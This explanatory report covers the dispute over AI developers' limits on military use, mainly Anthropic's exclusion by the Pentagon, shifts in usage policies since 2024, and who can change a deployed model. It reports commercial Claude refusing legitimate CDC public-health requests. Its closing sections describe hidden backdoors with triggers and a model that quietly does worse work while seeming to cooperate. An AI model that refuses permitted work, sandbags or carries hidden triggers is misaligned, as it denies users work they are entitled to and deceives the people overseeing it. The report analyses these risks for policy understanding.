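# AI developers' limits on military use and the government's authority to change how military models behave

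## What is in dispute when an AI supplier limits military use?

Armed forces now buy artificial intelligence from the same companies that sell it to offices and schools. The product is usually a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarize documents and write code, or carry out whole tasks when connected to other software. Developers, the companies that build these models, often restrict how customers may use them. When the customer is a military, these restrictions raise the question of whether the developer, the department that bought the model, or the legislature and the courts should decide how the state uses it.

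In early 2026, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) was demanding an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to give up two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

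The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each use in a different court. On August 27, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. On September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under the other statute by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse thinks the court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

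### From the developer to the military network

A finished model is a very large set of numbers, called model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or retrain it. An AI developer usually needs other companies to put the weights on a military network, because classified material may be kept only on systems the government has accredited for it. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by "Impact Level". Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified work, and levels 6 and 7 cover classified work.

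In November 2024 Anthropic announced an arrangement with Palantir, a defense software company, and Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider. Axios reported that officials would use Claude inside one of Palantir's level 6 systems, running on Amazon's cloud (*Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI*, 2024). Fortune (2026) credits the two partners with enabling Claude to become one of the few language models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

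Military analysts use Claude through products from prime contractors, the companies that contract directly with the government, rather than through accounts with Anthropic. The best-known of these products is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* describes as the military's main route to Claude. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers. Before a new version goes into service, the cloud providers and the Pentagon test it on prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic supplies the model and responds to feedback, but it does not run the tests and cannot see what military users type. This account comes from Anthropic's head of public sector business, and the district court relied on it after the government offered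 nothing to rebut it.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which the company runs the safety software around its models and its security-cleared engineers help the government. What a supplier can do once its model is in use depends largely on who operates the computers. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced a list of companies whose AI it would bring onto its level 6 and 7 networks, and Breaking Defense (2026) noted that Anthropic was not on the list.

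### Usage policies, trained behavior and runtime safeguards

Both courts count three kinds of restriction on Claude, and they work in quite different ways.

A usage policy is a set of contractual rules against using a model for certain purposes. Nothing in the software stops a customer who breaks them. The policy that Anthropic's Pentagon partners accepted, for example, banned mass surveillance of Americans but allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations. The district court called the policy "a purely contractual limit." Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

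Trained behavior is what a model tends to do or refuse because of how its developer trained it, whatever the contract says. One example, from the D.C. Circuit, is that Claude will not help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic also trains Claude on a written "constitution" of general principles, such as weighing helpfulness against the risk of harm. Developers can adjust trained behavior for a particular customer. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, Anthropic advertised that these models "refuse less when engaging with classified information." Training is less precise than a contract because it shifts tendencies, and a model can end up refusing requests that nobody at the company meant to forbid.

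A runtime safeguard is software around the model that monitors, filters or blocks requests while people are using the model. OpenAI runs classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers into acceptable and unacceptable, and it can update them while the Pentagon uses the system. The commercial version of Claude has similar safeguards. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

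Changing one of these limits does not change the others. A developer could sign an "any lawful use" clause and its model might still refuse a lawful request, because the refusal comes from training. Something similar happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, where Claude refused some prompts because the agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov.

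The two courts treated such refusals differently. The district court saw a problem that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix, and no sign that the health agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the result. The D.C. Circuit majority listed refusals of government requests among its reasons for upholding the exclusion. The health agency's trouble is weak evidence about Claude Gov, a different product that Anthropic built to avoid some of those refusals. But it shows that trained limits can get in a government user's way even when no one at the company has decided to object.

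### What "lawful" means for a military user

The scope of an "any lawful use" clause depends on what "lawful" means, and the rules that determine this come from several sources. Congress has passed statutes such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which regulates surveillance for intelligence purposes, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the armed forces for domestic law enforcement. The Constitution takes precedence over both, and its Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches.

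The law of armed conflict governs the fighting itself. It comes from treaties such as the Geneva Conventions and from long-standing custom among states. Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians, and they must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage.

The most relevant Pentagon policy here is Directive 3000.09, which sets the department's rules for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive itself, whereas amending a statute takes an act of Congress. OpenAI's contract bars the company's system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." If the department dropped such a requirement from its policy, the bar might cover less than it did when the contract was signed. OpenAI maintains that the bar would still cover as much,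 because in its view the contract fixes the rules as they stood at signing.

Executive officials often follow the executive branch's own interpretations of these rules before any court has ruled on them. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel describes its role as giving "controlling advice" to executive officials in *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions*. *Executive Order 14215* (Trump, 2025) made the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General binding on executive branch employees in their official work. Much of the advice is less formal. *The Law Presidents Make* (Renan, 2017) describes a diffuse practice in which lawyers, policymakers and political leaders work out legal positions together.

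### Four things a supplier might do

A developer that objects to how a military wants to use its model might decline to sell it, sell it with conditions, refuse to help change it later, or interfere with a system already in use.

Hardly anyone disputes a company's right to decline government business. Thayer (2026), writing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in the appeals case, accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. But the right has limits. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned at a February 24 meeting that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company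 to supply Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the government direct private industry for national defense.

Most of the argument about democracy concerns selling with conditions, as Anthropic did with its two restrictions. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." Thayer objects to "a private veto over lawful operations." Amodei had said publicly on February 26, the day before Hegseth's accusation, that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology case by case.

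The word "veto" covers two different arrangements in this dispute. When both sides write a ban into a contract beforehand, the customer can see the restriction and accept it or choose another supplier. Requiring the customer to phone the supplier for permission during an operation would be far more intrusive. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed this arrangement for exceptions to the restrictions at a meeting in December 2025. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself.

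A supplier might also sell the model and later refuse to change it. Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model the way a company patches ordinary software; it has to train a new model to replace the old one. If the Pentagon wanted a version that no longer refused some task, and the developer would not make it, the Pentagon would keep the model it had and get nothing new from that developer. How much this matters depends on how easily the Pentagon can switch suppliers. The Scientific American article *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir as saying it is "simple to swap out the models." The Pentagon nevertheless allowed six months for removing Claude, so installing a replacement is probably easier than the rest of the switch.

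Interference is a separate issue, in which the supplier disables or alters a system while soldiers are relying on it. Eric Hamilton, a government lawyer, told the district court in March that the government worried Anthropic "will manipulate the software," the Washington Examiner reported. Anthropic answered that it has no means of doing so. The district court found it undisputed that the company has no access to its models once they are in a national security system, and noted that the government had backed away from its earlier claim that it did.

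Anthropic could still hide a restriction in the next model it delivers. The court observed that many defense software vendors could try something similar, and that the Pentagon decides when a new model goes into service. Interference looks like sabotage when it is secret and done without the customer's consent. OpenAI's classifiers could also block a request in a live system, but the Pentagon agreed to a deployment in which OpenAI runs them.

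### Arguments that miss each other

Critics and defenders of Anthropic often argue about different items on this list. Within four pages of his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael both objects to contract terms that constrain the Pentagon beyond what the law requires and warns that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during combat. Defenders who reply that Anthropic cannot reach its deployed models address only the warning about combat. The argument that a private company should not set the terms of war supports the objection to the contract terms, but it gives no reason to expect sabotage. Thayer tries to connect the two concerns by arguing that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or set conditions on a critical technology creates operational risk even when the vendor intends no harm. This is a serious point about dependence, but it applies to any supplier that the military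 would struggle to replace.

Some of the worry is about the technology rather than the supplier's conduct. At the appeals argument in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true of every large language model. In the district court, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings users cannot inspect.

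The legitimacy of a supplier's limit on military use depends on how the supplier imposes it. A company that declines a sale needs little justification beyond the ordinary freedom to choose its customers. A condition of sale is easier to defend if the government can read the term, refuse it and buy from someone else than if it has no real alternative. Whether a supplier can justify refusing help after the sale depends largely on what help it promised and how much the military has come to rely on that help. Secret interference would need a much stronger justification than any of these, because it would override a decision that elected leaders and their officials had already made.

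The dispute raises questions about what developers have forbidden, how their rules have changed since 2024, who can technically change a model once it is on a military network, what a contract can rule out, and whether the government may punish a company that insists on its terms. Another question is how much a promise of "lawful use" restrains the government when its own lawyers change their reading of the law in wartime. Private companies may have restrained governments at war before, but that doesn't settle whether they should, or whether Congress and government purchasing rules could do it better.

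## How have AI developers' rules on military use changed since 2024?

At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Meta did not allow military use of their models, and Google had pledged not to build AI weapons. All three have since loosened those rules. Anthropic still bans weapons work in its general policy but makes exceptions for selected government customers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had fewer restrictions to begin with.

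A company can tighten its public usage policy while loosening the terms it gives a military. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish more detailed bans on weapons work than they did in 2024, but both let approved government customers do things that other customers may not.

### OpenAI and Google remove their bans

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". That day it published a rewritten policy that omitted "military and warfare" but still prohibited customers from using its services to harm people, giving "develop or use weapons" as an example. An army could now use ChatGPT for paperwork or code, as long as the work did not involve weapons or harming people.

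OpenAI did not announce the deletion, and The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) made it public. The changelog for OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists only clearer wording and "more service-specific guidance" for that date.

Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, first told The Intercept that the company wanted principles that were easy to remember. He then gave a more specific reason, that OpenAI wanted to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Verdict quotes a spokesperson as saying it was "not clear whether these beneficial use cases would have been allowed" under the old wording. That is believable, since a ban on "military" use would seem to cover even defensive work for DARPA. But OpenAI could have made an exception for defensive work instead of removing the word for every customer. Heidy Khlaaf,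 a safety engineer who reviewed the change for The Intercept, thought the new policy put legality ahead of safety, because much weapons development and warfare is lawful.

OpenAI has since added rules of a different kind. Its *Usage Policies* (2025), which took effect that October, barred customers from automating high-stakes national security decisions without human review. OpenAI (2026) told Amnesty International, the human rights group, that its policies had "long prohibited" this.

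In July 2026 OpenAI published a set of national security principles, which it introduced in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without appropriate human judgment, or attempts to evade the law and official oversight. It does not rule out offensive military operations, and it will consider targeting work under "heightened scrutiny". "Appropriate human judgment" requires people to decide in advance what type of target a system may engage, where, and for how long, but it does not require a person to approve each strike.

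OpenAI's general policy, in force since November 20, 2026, bans "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons" and any national security use that the company has not reviewed and approved. OpenAI can grant a partner an exception for a particular use. The written rule for ordinary customers is therefore stricter than in early 2024, but an approved military might get permission for work that the 2023 policy ruled out.

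Google's pledge was narrower than OpenAI's old ban and did not stop the company from selling office software to an army. Google published it in 2018, after employee protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. In its *AI Principles*, the company promised not to build weapons, or anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others to do so. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

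On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the list with three broad commitments to innovation, responsible development and collaboration. The blog post announcing the new principles, Google's *Responsible AI*, did not mention that the weapons and surveillance pledges were gone. Senator Markey's office published a letter criticizing the omission. Google still promises to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to weigh each project's benefits against its risks. So Google now judges weapons work case by case instead of refusing it as a category.

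### Anthropic and Meta write exceptions

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on June 6, banned customers from using Claude to design or produce weapons or for "battlefield management applications". It also let Anthropic agree different restrictions with certain government customers if the company judged the safeguards adequate.

In mid-2024, Anthropic announced the first exceptions to its usage policy for government agencies. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying sabotage campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. Anthropic kept its bans on weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The company said it aimed to enable beneficial government work while limiting misuse. Its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* lists the criteria for choosing agencies, including how much independent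 and democratic oversight an agency faces.

The Pentagon later got broader terms than these, and by January 2026 they permitted offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Yet in December 2025 Anthropic's public exceptions page still gave foreign intelligence analysis as its only example and listed malicious cyber operations among the remaining bans. Anthropic may not regard an authorized military operation as "malicious", but nobody could have worked out from that page what the Pentagon was allowed to do.

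Meanwhile, the rules for everyone else became more detailed. Anthropic reworded its law enforcement and surveillance limits in its *Usage policy update* (2025) and stated that it had not changed what they allowed. The current version of its *Usage Policy* extends the weapons ban to software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and keeps the clause on government contracts. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, gives this version's effective date as November 12, 2026.

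Meta's exception was simpler. Its policy for Llama, a family of models anyone can download, forbade use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and espionage, NDTV reported. In November 2024 the company exempted US national security agencies and their contractors. Clegg (2024), Meta's president of global affairs, announced the decision in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. Some of the uses he described were routine, such as summarizing aircraft maintenance documents. Others were closer to combat. Scale AI, a contractor, was adapting Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

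### xAI's shorter list

xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* of January 2025 barred customers from "critically harming human life" and from developing weapons of mass destruction. It also banned "espionage, spying", which would conflict with an intelligence agency's work. The current version, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, carries the company's new name and has the same wording on harm to life and weapons of mass destruction.

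Federal agencies that buy xAI's Grok models through the government's central purchasing office agree to follow the usage policy that xAI attaches to its terms. That policy bans critically harming human life, which, taken literally, would keep Grok out of most combat work. But in February 2026 a defense official confirmed that xAI had agreed to "all lawful" use on classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon agreement overrides the general policy.

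### The rules side by side

| Developer | Earlier rule | What became allowed | What stayed banned | Announcement and stated reason | Latest policy (late 2026 unless dated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | January 10, 2024: military work that involves no weapons or injury | Developing or using weapons; harming people | No announcement. Clarity, and room for work with DARPA | OpenAI bans weapons work, and national security use without its approval, but can grant exceptions |
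| Anthropic | No weapons design, battlefield management or tracking people without consent | Mid-2024: foreign intelligence analysis by selected agencies | Weapons, disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations | Announced. Beneficial government uses, with safeguards | Anthropic keeps a longer weapons ban and can still vary it by contract for governments |
| Meta | No military, warfare or espionage use | November 2024: use by US national security agencies and their contractors | The same uses by customers without an exemption | Announced. US security, and competition with China over open models | November 2024: the ban, with the US exemption |
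| Google | No weapons meant mainly to injure; no surveillance that violates international norms | February 4, 2025: no category of weapons or surveillance work ruled out in advance | Projects that conflict with international law and human rights | Announced the new principles but not the deletion. Global competition and national security | February 2026: Google (2026) reports that the 2025 principles still guide its work |
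| xAI | No critical harm to human life, weapons of mass destruction or espionage (January 2025) | February 2026: "all lawful" use on classified systems, by agreement | Critical harm and weapons of mass destruction, under the general policy | A defense official confirmed the agreement | SpaceXSI keeps the wording on critical harm and weapons of mass destruction |

### The July 2025 agreements

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. According to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), the money was for "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps rather than answering one question. The office's head, Doug Matty, mentioned warfighting as well as intelligence and business systems. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200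 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reports that xAI announced its award alongside a range of products for government buyers.

OpenAI had dropped its military ban 18 months before the awards, and Google had dropped its pledge five months before them. But companies did not have to loosen every rule to get an award. The Pentagon's version of Anthropic's policy already contained the two restrictions. Only that fall, during talks about a new deployment, did the Pentagon tell Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

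Military use grew quickly after the awards. Fortune (2026) reported that by September 2026, service members could use special versions of ChatGPT and Grok for sensitive unclassified work.

### Why did the companies change their rules?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all made their early changes while Joe Biden was president, so pressure from the Trump administration cannot explain them. The Pentagon was already interested in AI, though more cautious about it than it later became. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said most commercial offerings were not yet "technically mature enough to comply with our ethical AI principles."

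The reason for Google's change is less clear. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that it came about two weeks after Trump's inauguration, which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended. The timing is equally consistent with political pressure and with Google catching up with competitors that had already changed their rules. Google mentions neither explanation in its post.

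By 2026, political pressure on AI developers was explicit. On January 9, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. In a speech that month, he said he wanted military AI to work "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026). xAI and OpenAI accepted such terms in February. Google followed in April, after the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing. Nolan (2026) observed in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google could by then argue that refusing carried serious legal and business risks. Political pressure is a good explanation for the terms companies accepted in 2026, but it does not explain their 2024 rule changes well.

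Revenue is an obvious motive, but the early sums were modest. In September 2025 federal agencies could buy Grok for $0.42 per organization and ChatGPT for $1 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025). Meta gives Llama away. Low prices could lead agencies to depend on a product and pay more for it later, so a long-term commercial motive is plausible. None of the companies gave revenue as its reason, but they would be unlikely to do so even if it mattered.

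Meta most clearly cited competition with China as a reason for changing its rules. Clegg argued that the world would settle on one standard for open models, and that it should be American. Google referred more vaguely to a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it. OpenAI did not give this reason to The Intercept in 2024, but by July 2026 it was warning that democracies should not go without AI tools that their adversaries have. Rivalry is a decent argument for selling to the US military at all, but a much weaker one for removing a particular limit, since a company can supply intelligence analysts while still banning weapons design, as Anthropic did in 2024.

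Better models probably increased military demand more than they changed developers' principles. OpenAI cites changes in capabilities and safeguards among its reasons for a new approach. Anthropic, by contrast, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Its 2024 exceptions also applied only to models at "AI Safety Level 2", a grade for systems below the company's thresholds for more dangerous capabilities. If improvement alone had justified the exceptions, Anthropic would have had no reason to exclude its most capable future models.

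Anthropic has the best evidence that its 2024 change was a considered decision, because it announced a narrow exception and published its criteria. Meta at least argued for its change in public. OpenAI explained its reasoning late. Before publishing its 2026 principles, it held listening sessions with staff and got independent advice from David Kris, a national security expert, but it had signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon months earlier. This process may have been sincere and may shape what OpenAI approves from now on, but it cannot have been the reason for the agreement.

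### What employees objected to

On April 27, 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to refuse a classified contract with the Pentagon. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that more than 20 of them were directors or vice presidents. The employees objected particularly to lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. They also argued that unless Google turned down all classified work, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (Quartz, 2026).

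Google signed within days. It agreed to "any lawful government purpose" and described the deal as an amendment to an existing contract, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. In an internal memo, management told staff that Google "proudly" works with the US military. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told Nolan that the letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures, but there is no sign that it changed the terms. Some employees had not heard of the letter, because Google never clearly told them about the negotiations.

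In 2018, by contrast, a similar revolt led Google to give up Project Maven. A former employee who resigned over Maven gave Nolan several reasons why staff now have less influence. Layoffs have made technology workers easier to replace, and Google shut down many of the internal mailing lists that staff had used to organize. Management can also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have accepted similar terms, so a refusal by Google would no longer prevent the Pentagon from getting this kind of technology.

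Protest seems to have achieved more at OpenAI, where staff objected to the February agreement and at least one senior employee resigned while customers boycotted the company. Chief executive Sam Altman apologized for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The boycott makes it hard to tell how much employees influenced his response, but staff did help draft the July principles.

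At Google, some of the opposition has turned to formal organizing. In May, DeepMind workers in the UK began trying to form what would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The DeepMind researcher hoped, more modestly, that staff could use their remaining leverage to make management more open about military AI contracts.

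## Who can change how a military AI model behaves?

The Google employees who wrote to Pichai feared misuse that they would not know about or be able to stop. A supplier's power to stop misuse depends mainly on who runs the computers and who holds the model weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it overnight, but if it has given the customer a copy, it may have to wait until the customer wants the next version.

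### Five ways to change a model

The quickest way to change a model's behavior is to give it new instructions. Most AI products put standing instructions, which developers call a system prompt, ahead of whatever the user types. These might tell the model to act as a logistics assistant or to cite a document for every claim. The model's weights stay the same, and whoever wrote the instructions can reverse them in minutes. On a military network, the writer is usually the contractor whose product contains the model, or the department itself. A soldier using the product may never see the instructions and would notice a change only if the answers changed. However, telling a model to help with everything will not reliably make it do what its developer trained it to refuse.

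Filters, one kind of runtime safeguard, sit outside the model, so their operator can tighten or loosen them without changing the model's weights. Users notice when a filter starts to block their requests, though they may not know whether the filter or the model blocked them. They are much less likely to notice when a filter is loosened, because nothing visible happens. Some contracts require the supplier to adjust its filters, but the supplier can do this only if it has access to them.

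In retraining, the developer changes the model's weights by training it further, on new examples or with new rewards, until its tendencies shift. This takes computing power, skilled staff and access to the weights. Retraining can remove refusals that changing the filters would not affect, but it may also alter other behavior unintentionally, so a careful operator tests the model again afterwards.

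When a supplier retrains a model, customers usually receive a new version that replaces the old one. The new version may be better at most tasks and still differ in small ways that even its developer does not know about. It therefore matters who decides when to switch, and whether they can switch back.

Finally, the supplier can withdraw the service. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to do so. On June 12, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive requiring a license for the company's two most capable models, and Anthropic suspended access for all users worldwide, according to Patience (2026), in *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic’s Frontier Model*. Patience calls this the first time anyone had switched off a commercially deployed frontier model in real time on national security grounds. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty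 calls* reported that the directive barred foreign nationals from using the models, and that the government said it had learned of a way around their safeguards. The article also describes concern in the UK about relying on American technology. An allied military that used such a service could lose it because of a US government decision, even if the supplier wanted to continue. A copy of the model on the ally's own network would keep running, whether or not the ally still had a legal right to use it.

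### Three arrangements compared

Claude Gov is a closed model installed on government systems. Anthropic does not release the weights publicly, but a copy runs on accredited networks operated by other companies and the Pentagon. OpenAI's classified deployment runs on the supplier's cloud. Meta's Llama is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

| Change | Closed model on government systems | Model on the supplier's cloud | Open-weight model | Who would notice | Who could stop it |
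|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | The contractor or the Pentagon | The supplier, and the customer within the supplier's limits | Whoever runs the copy | Anyone who can read the instructions; users only if answers change | Whoever runs the software |
| Changed filters | The contractor or the Pentagon | The supplier | Whoever runs the copy, who can also remove the filters | Users notice new blocks but may miss a loosened filter | Whoever runs the filter; on the supplier's cloud, the government only through its contract or by leaving |
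| Retraining | The supplier, on its own computers; anyone else would need usable access to the weights | The supplier | Anyone with the weights and enough computing power | Whoever does the retraining; others only through testing | Whoever approves the retrained model for use |
| Replacement by a new version | The supplier builds it; the Pentagon decides whether to install it | The supplier, unless the contract gives the government a say | The developer releases it; whoever runs the copy decides whether to switch | The Pentagon, on its own systems; on the supplier's cloud, perhaps only the supplier | The Pentagon, on its own systems; on the supplier's cloud, the supplier |
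| Withdrawal | The supplier can stop sending new versions; only the contractor or the Pentagon can remove the old one | The supplier can cut off access, and the government may order it to | The developer can stop releasing versions but cannot recall copies | Users, immediately if access ends, gradually if only updates stop | The government, if a contract or statute lets it compel supply |

Where the model runs also determines how well a supplier can enforce its usage policy. A supplier that runs the model itself can look for forbidden uses and cut off a customer who persists. If a closed model runs on government systems, the supplier has to trust the customer or learn of a breach some other way. With open weights, the developer may be able to take legal action under its license, but it has no technical means of enforcement.

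Anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing tasks its developer ruled out. A government that wanted a model without a supplier's trained limits could therefore start from an open-weight model, if one was good enough for the job. It would then have to do the testing and maintenance that a supplier would otherwise help with. Officials may be unable to retrain a closed model even when it runs on a government network, because the contractor or cloud provider can let them use the model without letting them copy or alter its weights.

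OpenAI runs its own classifiers, so it has more technical control over its classified deployment than Anthropic has over Claude Gov. Technical control alone therefore cannot explain why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI and excluded Anthropic. The government could reasonably answer that a supplier that has agreed to "all lawful uses" has less reason to interfere. But that argument depends on the supplier's intentions, which can change after it signs.

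### What the court record shows about Claude Gov

Most of the public detail about Claude Gov comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector business. He is an interested witness, but the government relied on his description of the Pentagon's testing in its request for judgment without a trial. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the declaration as technical background and said the court's conclusion did not depend on it.

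On this account, Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model or shut it down, and the model does not learn from use or change by itself. A deployed Claude model takes in no new training data, which answers the claim in the Pentagon's memorandum that Claude could "drift", or degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

A static model can still behave unpredictably. It may answer the same question differently when asked twice, and unfamiliar documents or newly connected software can cause behavior that nobody saw in testing. The court accepted that language models can depart from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk increases when they act with little supervision. These are good reasons for a military to be careful with any model, but they do not give Anthropic any control over Claude.

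Anthropic also cannot watch how the model is used, because it sees neither the prompts nor the monitor's risk scores. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the appeals case, adds that the company cannot operate any of the software that monitors the model during use. Anthropic would therefore have no direct way to discover that an analyst was using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. For this reason, the district court treated the usage policy as purely contractual.

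In practice, Anthropic can influence Claude Gov only before the Pentagon puts a version into service. Before each new version replaces the last, the cloud providers and the Pentagon check its security and test it on realistic prompts, comparing its answers with baseline results from models and with human answers.

The claim about access in Anthropic's brief covers only "existing arrangements". A future contract could put Claude on servers that Anthropic runs, or let its engineers maintain the system. Either change would give the company more control, even if the model stayed the same.

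The government's account of the danger changed during the case. On March 17, 2026, Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government later told the district court that real-time access was not the Department of War's "true concern". It still worried that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update, meaning a new version with a harmful behavior that the company had deliberately trained into it.

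### Refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

The government also had an example of Claude interfering with an agency's work. In 2025, the commercial model refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The district court's order does not describe the prompts, but they may have been questions about dangerous diseases that are normal in public health work and would look alarming from an ordinary customer. The commercial product has both trained limits and runtime safeguards, and either could have caused the refusals.

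Anthropic worked on a fix with the government and outside partners, and an email from its side described the issue as "almost resolved". Government lawyers repeatedly brought up the incident, but the court found nothing to suggest that the CDC blamed Anthropic for even carelessness.

The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped tasks for government users "on more than one occasion", and it counted such refusals in favor of the exclusion. An agency user cannot negotiate over a refusal in the middle of a task, and the CDC needed the supplier's help to fix its problem.

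The Pentagon is less likely to be surprised this way because it uses Claude Gov and tests each version first, whereas the CDC found the problem while using the product. The incident gives agencies more reason to buy the right version and test it on their own work than to expect sabotage.

Refusals are also relatively easy to detect, because users complain when they don't get what they asked for. It would be harder to notice a model that appeared to cooperate but did the work slightly worse than it could.

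### What a supplier could do before delivery

In April 2026 the appeals court asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" it delivered them or their updates. The law firm Jones Walker noted that the district court had already considered the same factual question in its ruling, and thought the technical case for the exclusion would fail if the appeals judges read the record the same way. But the evidence that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model applies only to the "after" part of the question.

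The majority focused on what happens before delivery. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon could avoid surprises from new versions by keeping the model it has already tested. But it would then fall behind anyone who kept updating, and the gap might soon be large because the field moves so quickly.

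A supplier shapes every model before delivery, and most of this shaping is harmless or useful. The government is concerned about changes that the supplier does not disclose. Without telling the customer, a company might train a model to avoid certain military tasks, or to plan supply routes competently except when the prompt mentions a particular country. Researchers call hidden behavior a backdoor if it appears only under a particular condition, known as the trigger.

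Reviewers of conventional software can sometimes find a hidden rule by reading the source code. A language model's behavior instead comes from billions of numbers acting together. Researchers can interpret parts of this activity, but nobody can read a model's weights and certify that it contains no hidden rule.

There is no evidence that Anthropic has done anything of the kind to Claude Gov. In its brief, Anthropic argues that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and then secretly subverted the system, instead of refusing the terms in public. This is a good argument about the company's motives, but it does not rule out a rogue employee, or an outsider who tampers with the training data without the company's knowledge.

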